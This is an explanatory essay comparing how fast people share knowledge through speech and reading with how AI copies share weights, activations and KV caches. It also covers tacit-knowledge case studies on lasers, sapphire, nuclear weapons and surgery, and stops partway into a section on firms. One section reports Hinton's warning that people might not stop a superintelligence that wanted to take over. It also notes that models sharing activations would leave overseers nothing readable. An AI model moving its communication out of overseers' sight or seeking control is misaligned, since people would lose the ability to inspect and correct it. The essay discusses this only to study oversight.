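# How fast humans and AI systems can share what they know: speech and reading compared with shared weights and activations

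## The comparison and the claim behind it

People share what they know by speaking, writing and showing one another how to do things. AI systems can exchange text too, but copies of the same AI model can also send each other the long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. The best-known argument that this makes AI systems far better than people at sharing knowledge comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections, and it learns by changing the strengths of those connections.

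In a public interview on 31 May 2024, Hinton recalled thinking for fifty years that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain (machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). Early in 2023, he was trying to work out how analog hardware could run a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT that learns to predict the next piece of a text, on 30 watts. Analog hardware computes with continuously varying physical quantities instead of exact digits. The attempt convinced him that digital computation has an advantage no brain could ever have.

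The abstract for Hinton's MIT lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, comes closest to stating the argument in writing. Digital computers follow their instructions exactly, so any number of them can run the same network with the same connection strengths. Each machine receives a different part of the data and calculates how its connection strengths would have to change to do better on that part. The machines then average these changes and all apply the result. This leaves them identical again, and each machine's connection strengths now reflect data that it never processed.

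Brains cannot share knowledge this way. In a June 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that seeing every connection strength in another person's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. So a teacher has to produce sentences, and the listener has to find changes to their own brain that would have led them to say the same thing. He estimates that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits. In a lecture at Queen's University, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he asked the audience to imagine a thousand students who take one course each, share weights as they go, and after a few years all know the content of a thousand courses.

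### A network with two weights

*Weights* are the strengths of the connections between units. In an interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton describes a weight as the number of votes one unit casts for another to switch on. Learning might change a weight from 2.4 votes to 2.5. A large language model has about a trillion weights, according to *AI may soon outsmart humans*, a PoliticsHome article under Hinton's name, but two are enough to follow the argument.

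For example, a network might estimate the price of a bag of fruit by multiplying the number of melons by one weight and the number of pineapples by another, then adding the results. The weights start at 2.4 and 1.0, so the estimate for two melons and a pineapple is $5.80. The actual prices are $3.40 per melon and $3.00 per pineapple. Two machines run this network as *copies*, meaning they have the same layout and weights.

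Copy A now receives the record of a single melon that sold for $3.40. Its estimate was $2.40, a dollar too low. The *gradient* is the list of small changes to the weights that would reduce this error. Here it raises the melon weight and leaves the pineapple weight alone, since the bag held no pineapple. If each correction covers a tenth of the error, copy A's changes are +0.1 and 0. Copy B receives the record of a single pineapple that sold for $3.00. Its estimate was two dollars too low, so its changes are 0 and +0.2. The average of the two sets of changes is +0.05 and +0.1, which brings the weights in both copies to 2.45 and 1.10. Copy A's pineapple price has improved even though it has never received a record of a pineapple. After sixty rounds, both copies price both fruits to within ten cents.

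Averaging has also halved each correction, so a copy needs repetition to learn all of what another has learned. The copies can also train alone on several records before exchanging *updates*, meaning the total change in each copy's weights over that stretch of training.

A third network's builder put the pineapple weight first. Fully trained, this network holds 3.0 and 3.4, while a fully trained copy A holds 3.4 and 3.0. Both price every bag correctly, but averaging their weights position by position gives 3.2 and 3.2, which is wrong for both fruits. Two networks with the same size and knowledge can still be unable to pool weights, because the numbers in matching positions do different jobs. According to Hinton, this is true of any two brains.

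### Hinton's figures

A *bit* is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. The result of a coin toss gives one bit, and learning which of eight equally likely cards someone drew gives three bits. 100 bits are enough to identify one possibility among roughly a million trillion trillion.

Hinton gives different figures for the gap between people and machines in different talks. His most direct written figure is in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave on 2 June 2025. The others come from records of his spoken remarks: the transcripts already mentioned, an excerpt from the Big Technology Podcast in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and a summary of his lecture in Hobart, Australia, in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

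| Occasion | Between people | Between copies | Advantage of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interview, 31 May 2024 (Digital Watch) | "very slow", no number | "trillions of bits" | no number |
| Bristol lecture, 2 June 2025 (University of Bristol) | no number | no number | millions of times |
| Podcast, 16 June 2025 (The Singju Post) | about 100 bits a sentence, 10 bits a second | trillions of bits a second | billions of times |
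| Hobart lecture, 7 January 2026 (Stellar Moments) | about 100 bits a sentence | a billion bits | ten million times |
| Big Technology Podcast, undated (CEOInterviews) | no number | about a trillion bits per exchange | no number |

The ratios differ partly because they use different units. The Hobart ratio divides the size of one exchange between copies by the size of one sentence. In the June 2025 podcast, Hinton compares rates per second, and his numbers imply a larger ratio than he claimed, since a trillion bits a second is a hundred billion times ten bits a second. The trillion is a rough count of connections, at about one bit each. All of these figures measure the size of the message.

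Hinton gives a separate, much smaller figure for the resulting difference in knowledge. In the Bristol abstract, he claims that copies are millions of times more efficient at sharing, and that this is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

### Four routes between models

Weights last until further training changes them. A model also computes temporary numbers, called *activations*, while it processes an input. In the fruit network, the 4.8 for two melons and the 1.0 for a pineapple are activations, and they are gone when the next bag arrives. A language model has vastly more of them. The article in PoliticsHome uses the example of the word fragment "may", which could be a month, a name or a verb. The model gives the fragment activity levels for features such as "has to do with time", and the level for that feature goes up if "feb" is nearby.

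The model also computes a *key* and a *value* for each fragment. It uses the key to determine how relevant the fragment is to later ones, and the value is the content it passes on to them. The *KV cache* stores these keys and values for all the text the model has processed so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word.

That gives AI systems four ways to share. The simplest is text, which one model writes and another reads. The models need only share a language, so they can be of entirely different kinds, and a person can read the text too. Text changes the receiving model's activations and KV cache but not its weights. Its effect lasts only while the text stays in the model's context, unless someone saves it in an *external memory*, such as a file of notes that the model reads later.

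A model can also send its activations or its KV cache instead of words. Researchers call this *latent communication*. It requires that a number in a given position represent the same thing in both models. Copies with identical weights meet that condition automatically. Two different models need a converter between their internal formats, which someone has to build or train. Here too, the receiver's weights stay the same.

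In Hinton's argument, models share what they have learned by exchanging weight changes. This method has the strictest requirements, because the two models must have the same layout and their weights must correspond position by position. In practice, that correspondence usually means that both models started from the same weights. But what they learn this way lasts. Engineers call it *model merging* when they combine the weights of models they trained separately.

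The remaining route is *distillation*, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. The third fruit network, the one that ruined the average, could learn this way from copy A. If we feed both networks the same bags and adjust the third until its prices match copy A's, it will arrive at the right weights in its own order. The two networks need inputs they can both process and comparable outputs, but their internal structures don't have to correspond.

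A language model's output can contain more information than the words it prints. In an example from Hinton's lecture at Queen's University, as summarised by Stellar Moments, the teacher model supplies 32,000 probabilities, one for every fragment of text that might come next. Even the tiny probabilities are informative, since they show that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. Matching these probabilities is simplest if the two models divide text into the same fragments. Hinton sees teaching people as a version of this method. In the MIT abstract, he describes a young analog computer learning by mimicking the outputs of an older one, and calls education "a slow and painful process".

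### The disagreement, and why it bears on oversight

Hinton expects sharing knowledge through weights to give digital minds a decisive lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier listed "memory sharing" among the advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He wrote that biological brains need long training and mentorship, whereas a billion copies of an AI program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Bostrom added that direct transfer needs standard formats for representing what a mind knows, so it would not work between just any pair of machines, and it would not work between the first computer emulations of human brains. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences,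 Uploads, and Digital Minds* also lists improved communication and the transfer of skills among these advantages.

Sceptics answer that the picture fits a narrow case. Averaging works for copies that start out identical and stay close together, but merging models that have trained separately often fails. They also point out that the copies in Hinton's main example, which read the internet to produce GPT-4, were still being trained, while copies that answer the public run on fixed weights. What one of these copies picks up in a conversation stays in its KV cache, and other copies benefit only if someone saves it as text or uses it in later training. At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award, described current practice in a way that fits this objection, though he was not replying to Hinton. In the account given by Shanghai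 Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), most machine learning serves to transfer human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI".

How fast people and AI systems can share knowledge matters for whether people could keep up with AI systems well enough to oversee them. In his MIT abstract, Hinton goes directly from shared weights to the warning that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take over. Asked about the risks of AI in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he could think of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother.

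Enhancing people's abilities might not close the gap. A person given a perfect memory by a drug or an implant would still have to explain things to colleagues in sentences. If Hinton is right about brains, even a device that read out every connection in an expert's brain would produce a list that no other brain could use. The members of a committee of enhanced overseers would each know more, but they would still share it only as fast as they could talk, while the AI systems they were reviewing shared what they knew through weights.

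The route also determines what overseers can inspect. Models that work together in text leave a record that people can read, although they may produce it faster than anyone can read it. Models that share activations or weight changes leave only numbers. According to Stellar Moments, Hinton warned in Hobart that people can follow the reasoning of current systems because it is in English, and that they will lose this ability if AI systems develop more efficient languages of their own. If the sceptics are right and AI systems continue to share mostly through text, overseers will keep a readable record, and their main difficulty will be the amount of reading.

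## Laboratory measurements of human information rates

Measurements support Hinton's round figure of about ten bits a second for talk between people. Linguists have recorded how many syllables people speak per second and estimated how much information each syllable carries. Neuroscientists have calculated information rates for typing, reading, memorising cards and other tasks with a clear standard of success. The results run from about 5 to about 50 bits a second, and much of the spread comes from differences in how the researchers counted information.

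### Speech in 17 languages

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared how fast people convey information in 17 languages from nine families across Europe and Asia. The team recorded 170 adults reading aloud in their native languages. They used 15 texts of three to five connected sentences, with the same content in every language. Each reader read a text once silently and at least twice aloud, and the team analysed the second or third reading aloud. They cut out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and divided the number of syllables by the remaining time. They counted the syllables in each word's dictionary pronunciation, so "probably" has three even if the speaker drops one.

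Speakers averaged 6.63 syllables a second, ranging from about 4.3 for the slowest to 9.1 for the fastest. But syllables carry more information in some languages than in others. Japanese has a few hundred distinct syllables and English has almost 7,000, so a syllable usually rules out more alternatives in English.

To put a number on this, the team turned from the recordings to large collections of written text. They converted the words into syllables and counted how often each syllable follows each other syllable. A syllable that turns up with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If "ter" came next in a quarter of the words that had just reached "wa", it would carry two bits there. If it came next in only one word in 32, it would carry five. The average over all pairs of syllables is

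bits per syllable = −Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)]

where *x* is the previous syllable, *y* is the current one, and p(x, y) is how often the two occur as a pair. The results ranged from 4.8 bits for Basque to 8.0 for Vietnamese.

Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gave an average information rate of 39.15 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables talk faster, which evens out much of the difference. To reach 39 bits a second, a Basque speaker needs just over eight syllables a second and a Vietnamese speaker just under five. Information rates still vary by 13% around their average, compared with about 17% for speech rates.

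The method predicts each syllable only from the one before it in the same word or, for a first syllable, from the fact that a word is starting. Coupé and colleagues could not look across word boundaries because their sources for several languages listed word frequencies, not running text. They suggest using a longer context in later research.

Their readers were also reading aloud sentences that someone else had written, and no listeners took part. The figure of 39 bits per second therefore measures the output of practised native speakers, not how much a listener would take in. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compares first- and second-language speakers reading the same texts in English, French and Spanish. The second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the same text, so they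 conveyed substantially less of its information each second.

### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) reach a much lower figure in their review *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They took published studies, world records and competition results, and calculated how many bits per second each performance required. They count only the differences in behaviour that matter to the task. For typing, they count which key is pressed, because that changes the text, but ignore millisecond differences in timing, which don't.

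An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, for a rate of nearly 48 bits a second. But English is easy to predict. Most people who read "Can you guess the next let" know what comes next. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the *entropy* of English, the average information in each character for someone who already knows the text before it. Zheng and Meister put his result at about one bit, which gives the typist a rate of about ten bits a second. Typists evidently depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

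The same approach gives these rates for other tasks, all from Zheng and Meister:

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | Information in the choice, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | Possible placements of each piece | about 7 |
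| Typing English | Ten characters a second | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | Actions per minute, at one bit each | about 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between small targets | Best performance over about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
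| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Seven to nine letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Recognising line drawings | Typically two out of 1,000 nouns in half a second | 30–50 |

"About ten" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a tenfold range around it. Zheng and Meister consider many of their numbers reliable to within a factor of two, but at least one, the seven bits a second for Tetris, looks too low given their own inputs. They give a T-shaped piece 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and say the best players place three to four pieces a second, which comes to between 16 and 21 bits a second. The correction would not affect their main point, which concerns a ratio of many millions.

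The memory contests come closest to measuring what a person can take in and keep. The card champion, who had to wait until five minutes after first seeing the deck to recall it, averaged almost 18 bits a second over the time spent looking. But memorising a deck is very different from learning a skill or understanding a subject, and few people could match a champion.

Zheng and Meister also calculate that someone who took in ten bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would collect about 30 billion bits, or just under four gigabytes. Hinton's figure for one exchange between copies of a model, a trillion bits, is more than thirty times that. The two amounts are not directly comparable, though, because the trillion is the size of a message and the 30 billion includes only what the person could not have predicted.

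### Two figures for the same speech

The review by Zheng and Meister gives two rates for speech, 39 and 13 bits a second. The first comes from Coupé and colleagues. Zheng and Meister calculated the second from 160 words a minute, a recommended pace for narrating instructional material, and Shannon's figure of one bit per character.

Most of the difference comes from how much the listener can predict. Suppose that one English word in 128 begins with the syllable "wa". A method that ignores the preceding words assigns that syllable seven bits whenever it starts a word. But if a listener has just heard "she washed her hands with soap and" and is 90% sure that the next word is "water", the same syllable carries about 0.15 bits. Few words are that predictable, but nearly every word in a conversation is more predictable than it would be in a random list. Speakers slow down for unexpected words,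 so they can't keep the same pace in sentences full of them.

For a fluent listener following a talk, 13 bits a second is a better estimate than 39, because an information rate should count only what the receiver could not already predict. The higher figure would suit a listener who heard the words in shuffled order. The two studies also measured pace differently. Coupé and colleagues removed long pauses from their recordings, while a rate in words per minute includes them.

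Hinton's figure of 100 bits for a sentence fits the lower estimate well. At one bit per character, 100 bits is 100 characters, or about twenty words, which take seven or eight seconds to say at 160 words a minute.

### Reading and fast listening

People can read faster than others normally talk. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading rate of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Reading aloud averaged 183 words a minute. At five characters a word and Shannon's one bit per character, the silent reading rate is about 20 bits a second. For fiction, which has shorter words, Brysbaert found a rate of 260 words a minute, or about 22 bits a second.

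The information rate implied by Brysbaert's average reading speed is well below the 28 to 45 bits a second that Zheng and Meister list. They assumed that the eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine new letters each time, which implies reading speeds of 336 to 540 words a minute. Brysbaert's average is the safer basis because it comes from measured reading times. Brysbaert also concludes that earlier work overestimated reading speed, and finds no evidence that readers have separate "gears", apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. According to Zheng and Meister, speed readers can reach 700 words a minute by skimming, but they understand less.

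Listeners can keep up with faster speech than they usually hear. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which people still understood recordings well at up to 275 words a minute. That is about 23 bits a second, close to the rate for silent reading. So in ordinary conversation, the speaker's pace probably limits the exchange more than the listener's comprehension does. Someone who switches from a live talk to its transcript, or to a recording played at nearly double speed, may take in information roughly 50 to 70% faster, but the rate is still in the tens of bits a second.

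### What the ten bits leave out

The senses collect far more than the ten bits a second of human behaviour. A cone, a light-sensitive cell used for daytime vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and change roughly 20 times a second. From this Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in an eye about 1.6 billion. That is about 100 million times the rate of behaviour, a gap they regard as unexplained. Slow neurons can't be the reason, since a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about ten bits a second.

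The billion bits a second is a *channel capacity*, the most information a link could carry, whereas the ten bits a second is an estimate of what a person uses. The retina already compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. A person watching a video call receives millions of bits a second and, on this account, uses about ten.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the review leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he considers the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that including unconscious processes could give much higher rates. In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook's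 *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) cites the reply as an example of the resistance that Zheng and Meister expected.

Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates that human posture conveys about 465 bits a second. It counts 14 major joint groups, allows each of them ten positions, and samples them ten times a second, with each position worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The calculation assumes that each joint's position is independent of its earlier positions and of the other joints, but a shoulder is almost always close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, and the joints move together. The estimate is therefore closer to a channel capacity than to an information rate, though the true rate for a moving body could still be well above ten bits a second.

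Zheng and Meister's definition partly answers this, because it deliberately excludes such movements. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) illustrates the difference with a person turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Choosing the turn takes a few bits. The finger positions, grip, touch and constant small corrections involved in carrying it out don't count, because they all serve the same choice. So the two sides disagree partly about what a person's "information rate" should include.

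The objection hardly affects estimates for speech and reading, where the words are what matters. It applies more to teaching by demonstration, because an apprentice may need to learn movements that the ten-bit estimate excludes and that the expert cannot put into words.

Zheng and Meister answer a related objection, that people might absorb a great deal from their surroundings without noticing. They cite an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes partly reorganised the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes had narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning that change perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. A visible change in the brain can therefore reflect very little information. The example doesn't rule out other kinds of unconscious learning. Zheng and Meister accept that such learning is possible in principle,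 but they find no convincing proposal for how it would work.

### Whether a brain implant would raise the rate

A *brain-computer interface* (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by recording its activity, stimulating it, or both. Elon Musk has said that the implant company Neuralink aims to give people a connection fast enough for symbiosis with AI, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. If the mouth and hands limit people to tens of bits a second, bypassing them should make communication much faster.

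Zheng and Meister predict that a direct link between Musk's brain and a computer would carry only about ten bits a second, which a telephone could handle. Part of their evidence is the blindfolded Rubik's cube record, in which the solver spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube and 7.3 seconds turning it. If the hands were the main obstacle, studying the cube should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

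The prediction is still an extrapolation. Jiang points out that the existing estimates come from people acting through their own bodies on fixed tasks, so they don't show whether the brain produces plans or meanings faster than people can express them. Jiang nevertheless expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. More electrodes can reduce errors and help software predict the next word, and these gains may be large at first. But an implant that detects more brain activity also picks up words a person is reading silently, imagining or deciding not to say. Only the user can determine which of these words are the message, so as the device detects more, the exchange depends more on how quickly the user can choose and confirm.

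Most of the devices with measured rates so far are meant to restore communication to people who have lost it. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 system that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. A 2023 system decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. Calculated the same way as the typing rate, that is about 5.2 bits a second, half the typist's rate. Neither result tests the prediction, because a device would have to match ordinary speech before it could show whether the brain can go faster.

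Researchers measure cursor control by scoring each movement's difficulty in bits and dividing by the time taken. In the usual formula, reaching a target that is seven times as far away as it is wide counts as log₂(7 + 1), or three bits. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports 0.32 to 0.47 bits a second for Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, and 4.78 to 6.37 for an ordinary mouse. The Brainfingers result doesn't show what implants can achieve. Bits of pointing measure precision of movement, so they don't convert into bits of text.

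Surgeons have tried to send information into the brain by implanting electrodes in the eyes of blind people and feeding in images from a camera. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that, after decades of such work, all the patients remained legally blind. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, since a person would use only a few bits per second of the visual information anyway.

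A direct link between two brains would still be limited at both ends, because the sender would have to settle on something to send and the receiver would have to make sense of it. If Zheng and Meister are right, the link would carry roughly as much as a phone call. Sending raw brain activity would run into the mismatch that Hinton describes. Jiang gives the example of two pianists: for one's pattern of brain activity to work in the other, it would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and past experience all at once. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it, and leaves open whether stimulation could ever write facts or concepts directly into a brain.

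## Case studies of what experts cannot put into words

Speech and reading rates cover only knowledge that someone has put into words. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, and may even be entirely wrong about how it works. We can recognize a friend's face at a glance, but any description we gave of it would also fit millions of other people.

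According to Polanyi, experts have trouble listing the parts of a skill because they know those parts mainly through the whole performance. A batsman pays attention to the ball, not to the bat or the many small movements he relies on. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the ball.

People do teach one another to ride bicycles, but Polanyi argues that the instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about AI systems by noting that nobody learns the saxophone from another student's notes. On this view, much of the time it takes to pass on a skill is spent on practice rather than communication.

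The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the term covers several different things. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. Examples are the unwritten rules of a language and the sense of what other road users will do that a cyclist needs in traffic.

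Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people could in principle write down relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but not collective tacit knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. A written account of a bodily skill may still be useless to a learner, just as the physics of balance doesn't help someone who is already falling off a bicycle.

### A laser that nobody built from written instructions

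Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

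None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people moving between them. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved a longer stay at the other laboratory. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and failed both times.

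In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the electric charge, on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode would be too long for the current to rise fast enough, and the laser would not work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

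Visits often failed too, because the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One had four contradictory theories of how they worked. Another laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one group found impossible. But a second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

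Competition also kept people quiet. One scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never gave enough detail to repeat the work. The study therefore shows that the available documents were not enough, but it does not show that no document could be. Collins later classed much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge as relational. He had also chosen a new, experimental field where the effect would be easy to see, and he accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without any contact.

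### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A crystal's *quality factor*, or Q, describes how long it rings after someone sets it vibrating. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Western physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but none of them could measure a Q above about 50 million in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that was trying to match the Moscow results.

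To measure the Q of sapphire, physicists hang a small cylinder of it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it ring, and record how fast the vibration dies away. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured Q. In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group still could not get a high reading. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999, and after a 90-hour week the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

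Watching Checkhov had changed how the Glasgow group worked. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He spent half as long pumping out air before trial runs and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He used fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire, and sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. The group said the most important thing they learned was patience. They had been accepting a reading after a morning of similar results, while Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

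Some of this was already in print. The Russians' book mentioned a film of pork fat, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. Collins's article describes most of Checkhov's method in ordinary sentences. Matters of degree, such as how much grease is enough, remain hard to write down. Collins suggests that scientists should also report how many attempts a measurement took, so that others know how long to persevere. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, so it was possible to succeed without contact.

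Neither study yields a rate in bits. At ten bits a second, 90 hours would come to about three million bits, but that figure reflects only how long the physicists worked together. To calculate how much information passed between them, Collins would have needed to know which of Checkhov's actions the others could already predict, and which ones mattered. A capable group failed while it relied on documents and succeeded after working with an expert, but with so few laboratories, we can't tell how long the group would have needed on its own.

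### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

Knowledge that passes only from person to person can disappear when those people die. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi argue that this could happen with nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built them for perhaps two generations, the diagrams and textbooks would survive but the working skill might not, and people who wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent it.

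The history of the atomic bomb provides part of the evidence. The original plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, provided for 18 physicists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material, and had underestimated practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

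MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had computer models of up to a million lines of code, but said they still relied on judgement to know when to trust the models. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

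The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem. As the chapter acknowledges, some designers were opposing a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to say that computer models could not replace experience. They also worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, whereas simpler designs allow more. The historical comparison also has a problem, because much of the Soviet effort went into building a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Britain took longer than the original project even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, so personal contact did not guarantee a quick copy.

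Later programmes also count against the idea that nuclear weapons depend on skills learned in person. Most had little contact with earlier ones, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes a secret American experiment in the 1960s in which three physicists with no weapons experience produced a design from unclassified sources. Nobody built it, so the experiment tested how far reading could help them design a bomb, but not whether they could make one. Overall, the evidence makes it more plausible that lost skills could be relearned, slowly and expensively, than that they would be lost permanently.

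### Counting what experts leave out

Collins could say that something was missing from the instructions, but not how much. Education researchers have tried to measure how much experts leave out. Yates, Feldon and Clark state in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. *Cognitive task analysis* is a set of structured interviewing methods for recovering what was omitted. The interviewer takes the expert through a task step by step and asks what they look for, what they decide and why.

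*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much expert surgeons leave out when they teach. Researchers filmed three of them teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed three other surgeons to draw up a list of 46 steps, and compared it with transcripts of the teaching. On average, the surgeons who taught left out 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions.

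The three experts then gave interviews themselves. On average, they covered 44% of the steps when they described the procedure freely and 66% when they answered structured questions, which still left out about a third. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, reports the gain as 22% more steps, but the gain was 22 percentage points, which is a 50% increase in the number of steps.

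These percentages are rough because they come from only three surgeons and a list of five decisions. The list includes only steps that some surgeon stated in an interview, so the percentages leave out anything that no surgeon could put into words. Because the researchers compared transcripts, a movement that a surgeon demonstrated but didn't mention would also count as missing. The study is therefore best read as a measure of what experts could say but don't, which is close to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

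Recovering these steps seems to help learners. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis had an effect size of 0.871. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught this way did better than about 80% of the comparison group. However, Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that the lessons in earlier studies contained more complete information from experts but were also organised differently, so some of the benefit may have come from better lesson design.

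### Why good practice spreads slowly inside firms

Companies have a strong incentive to copy practices that already work in one of their own offices or factories, but they often find it difficult. Gabriel Szulanski examined 122 of these transfers in eight companies in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), using 271 questionnaire responses from people who had supplied a practice, received it or watched the transfer from outside.

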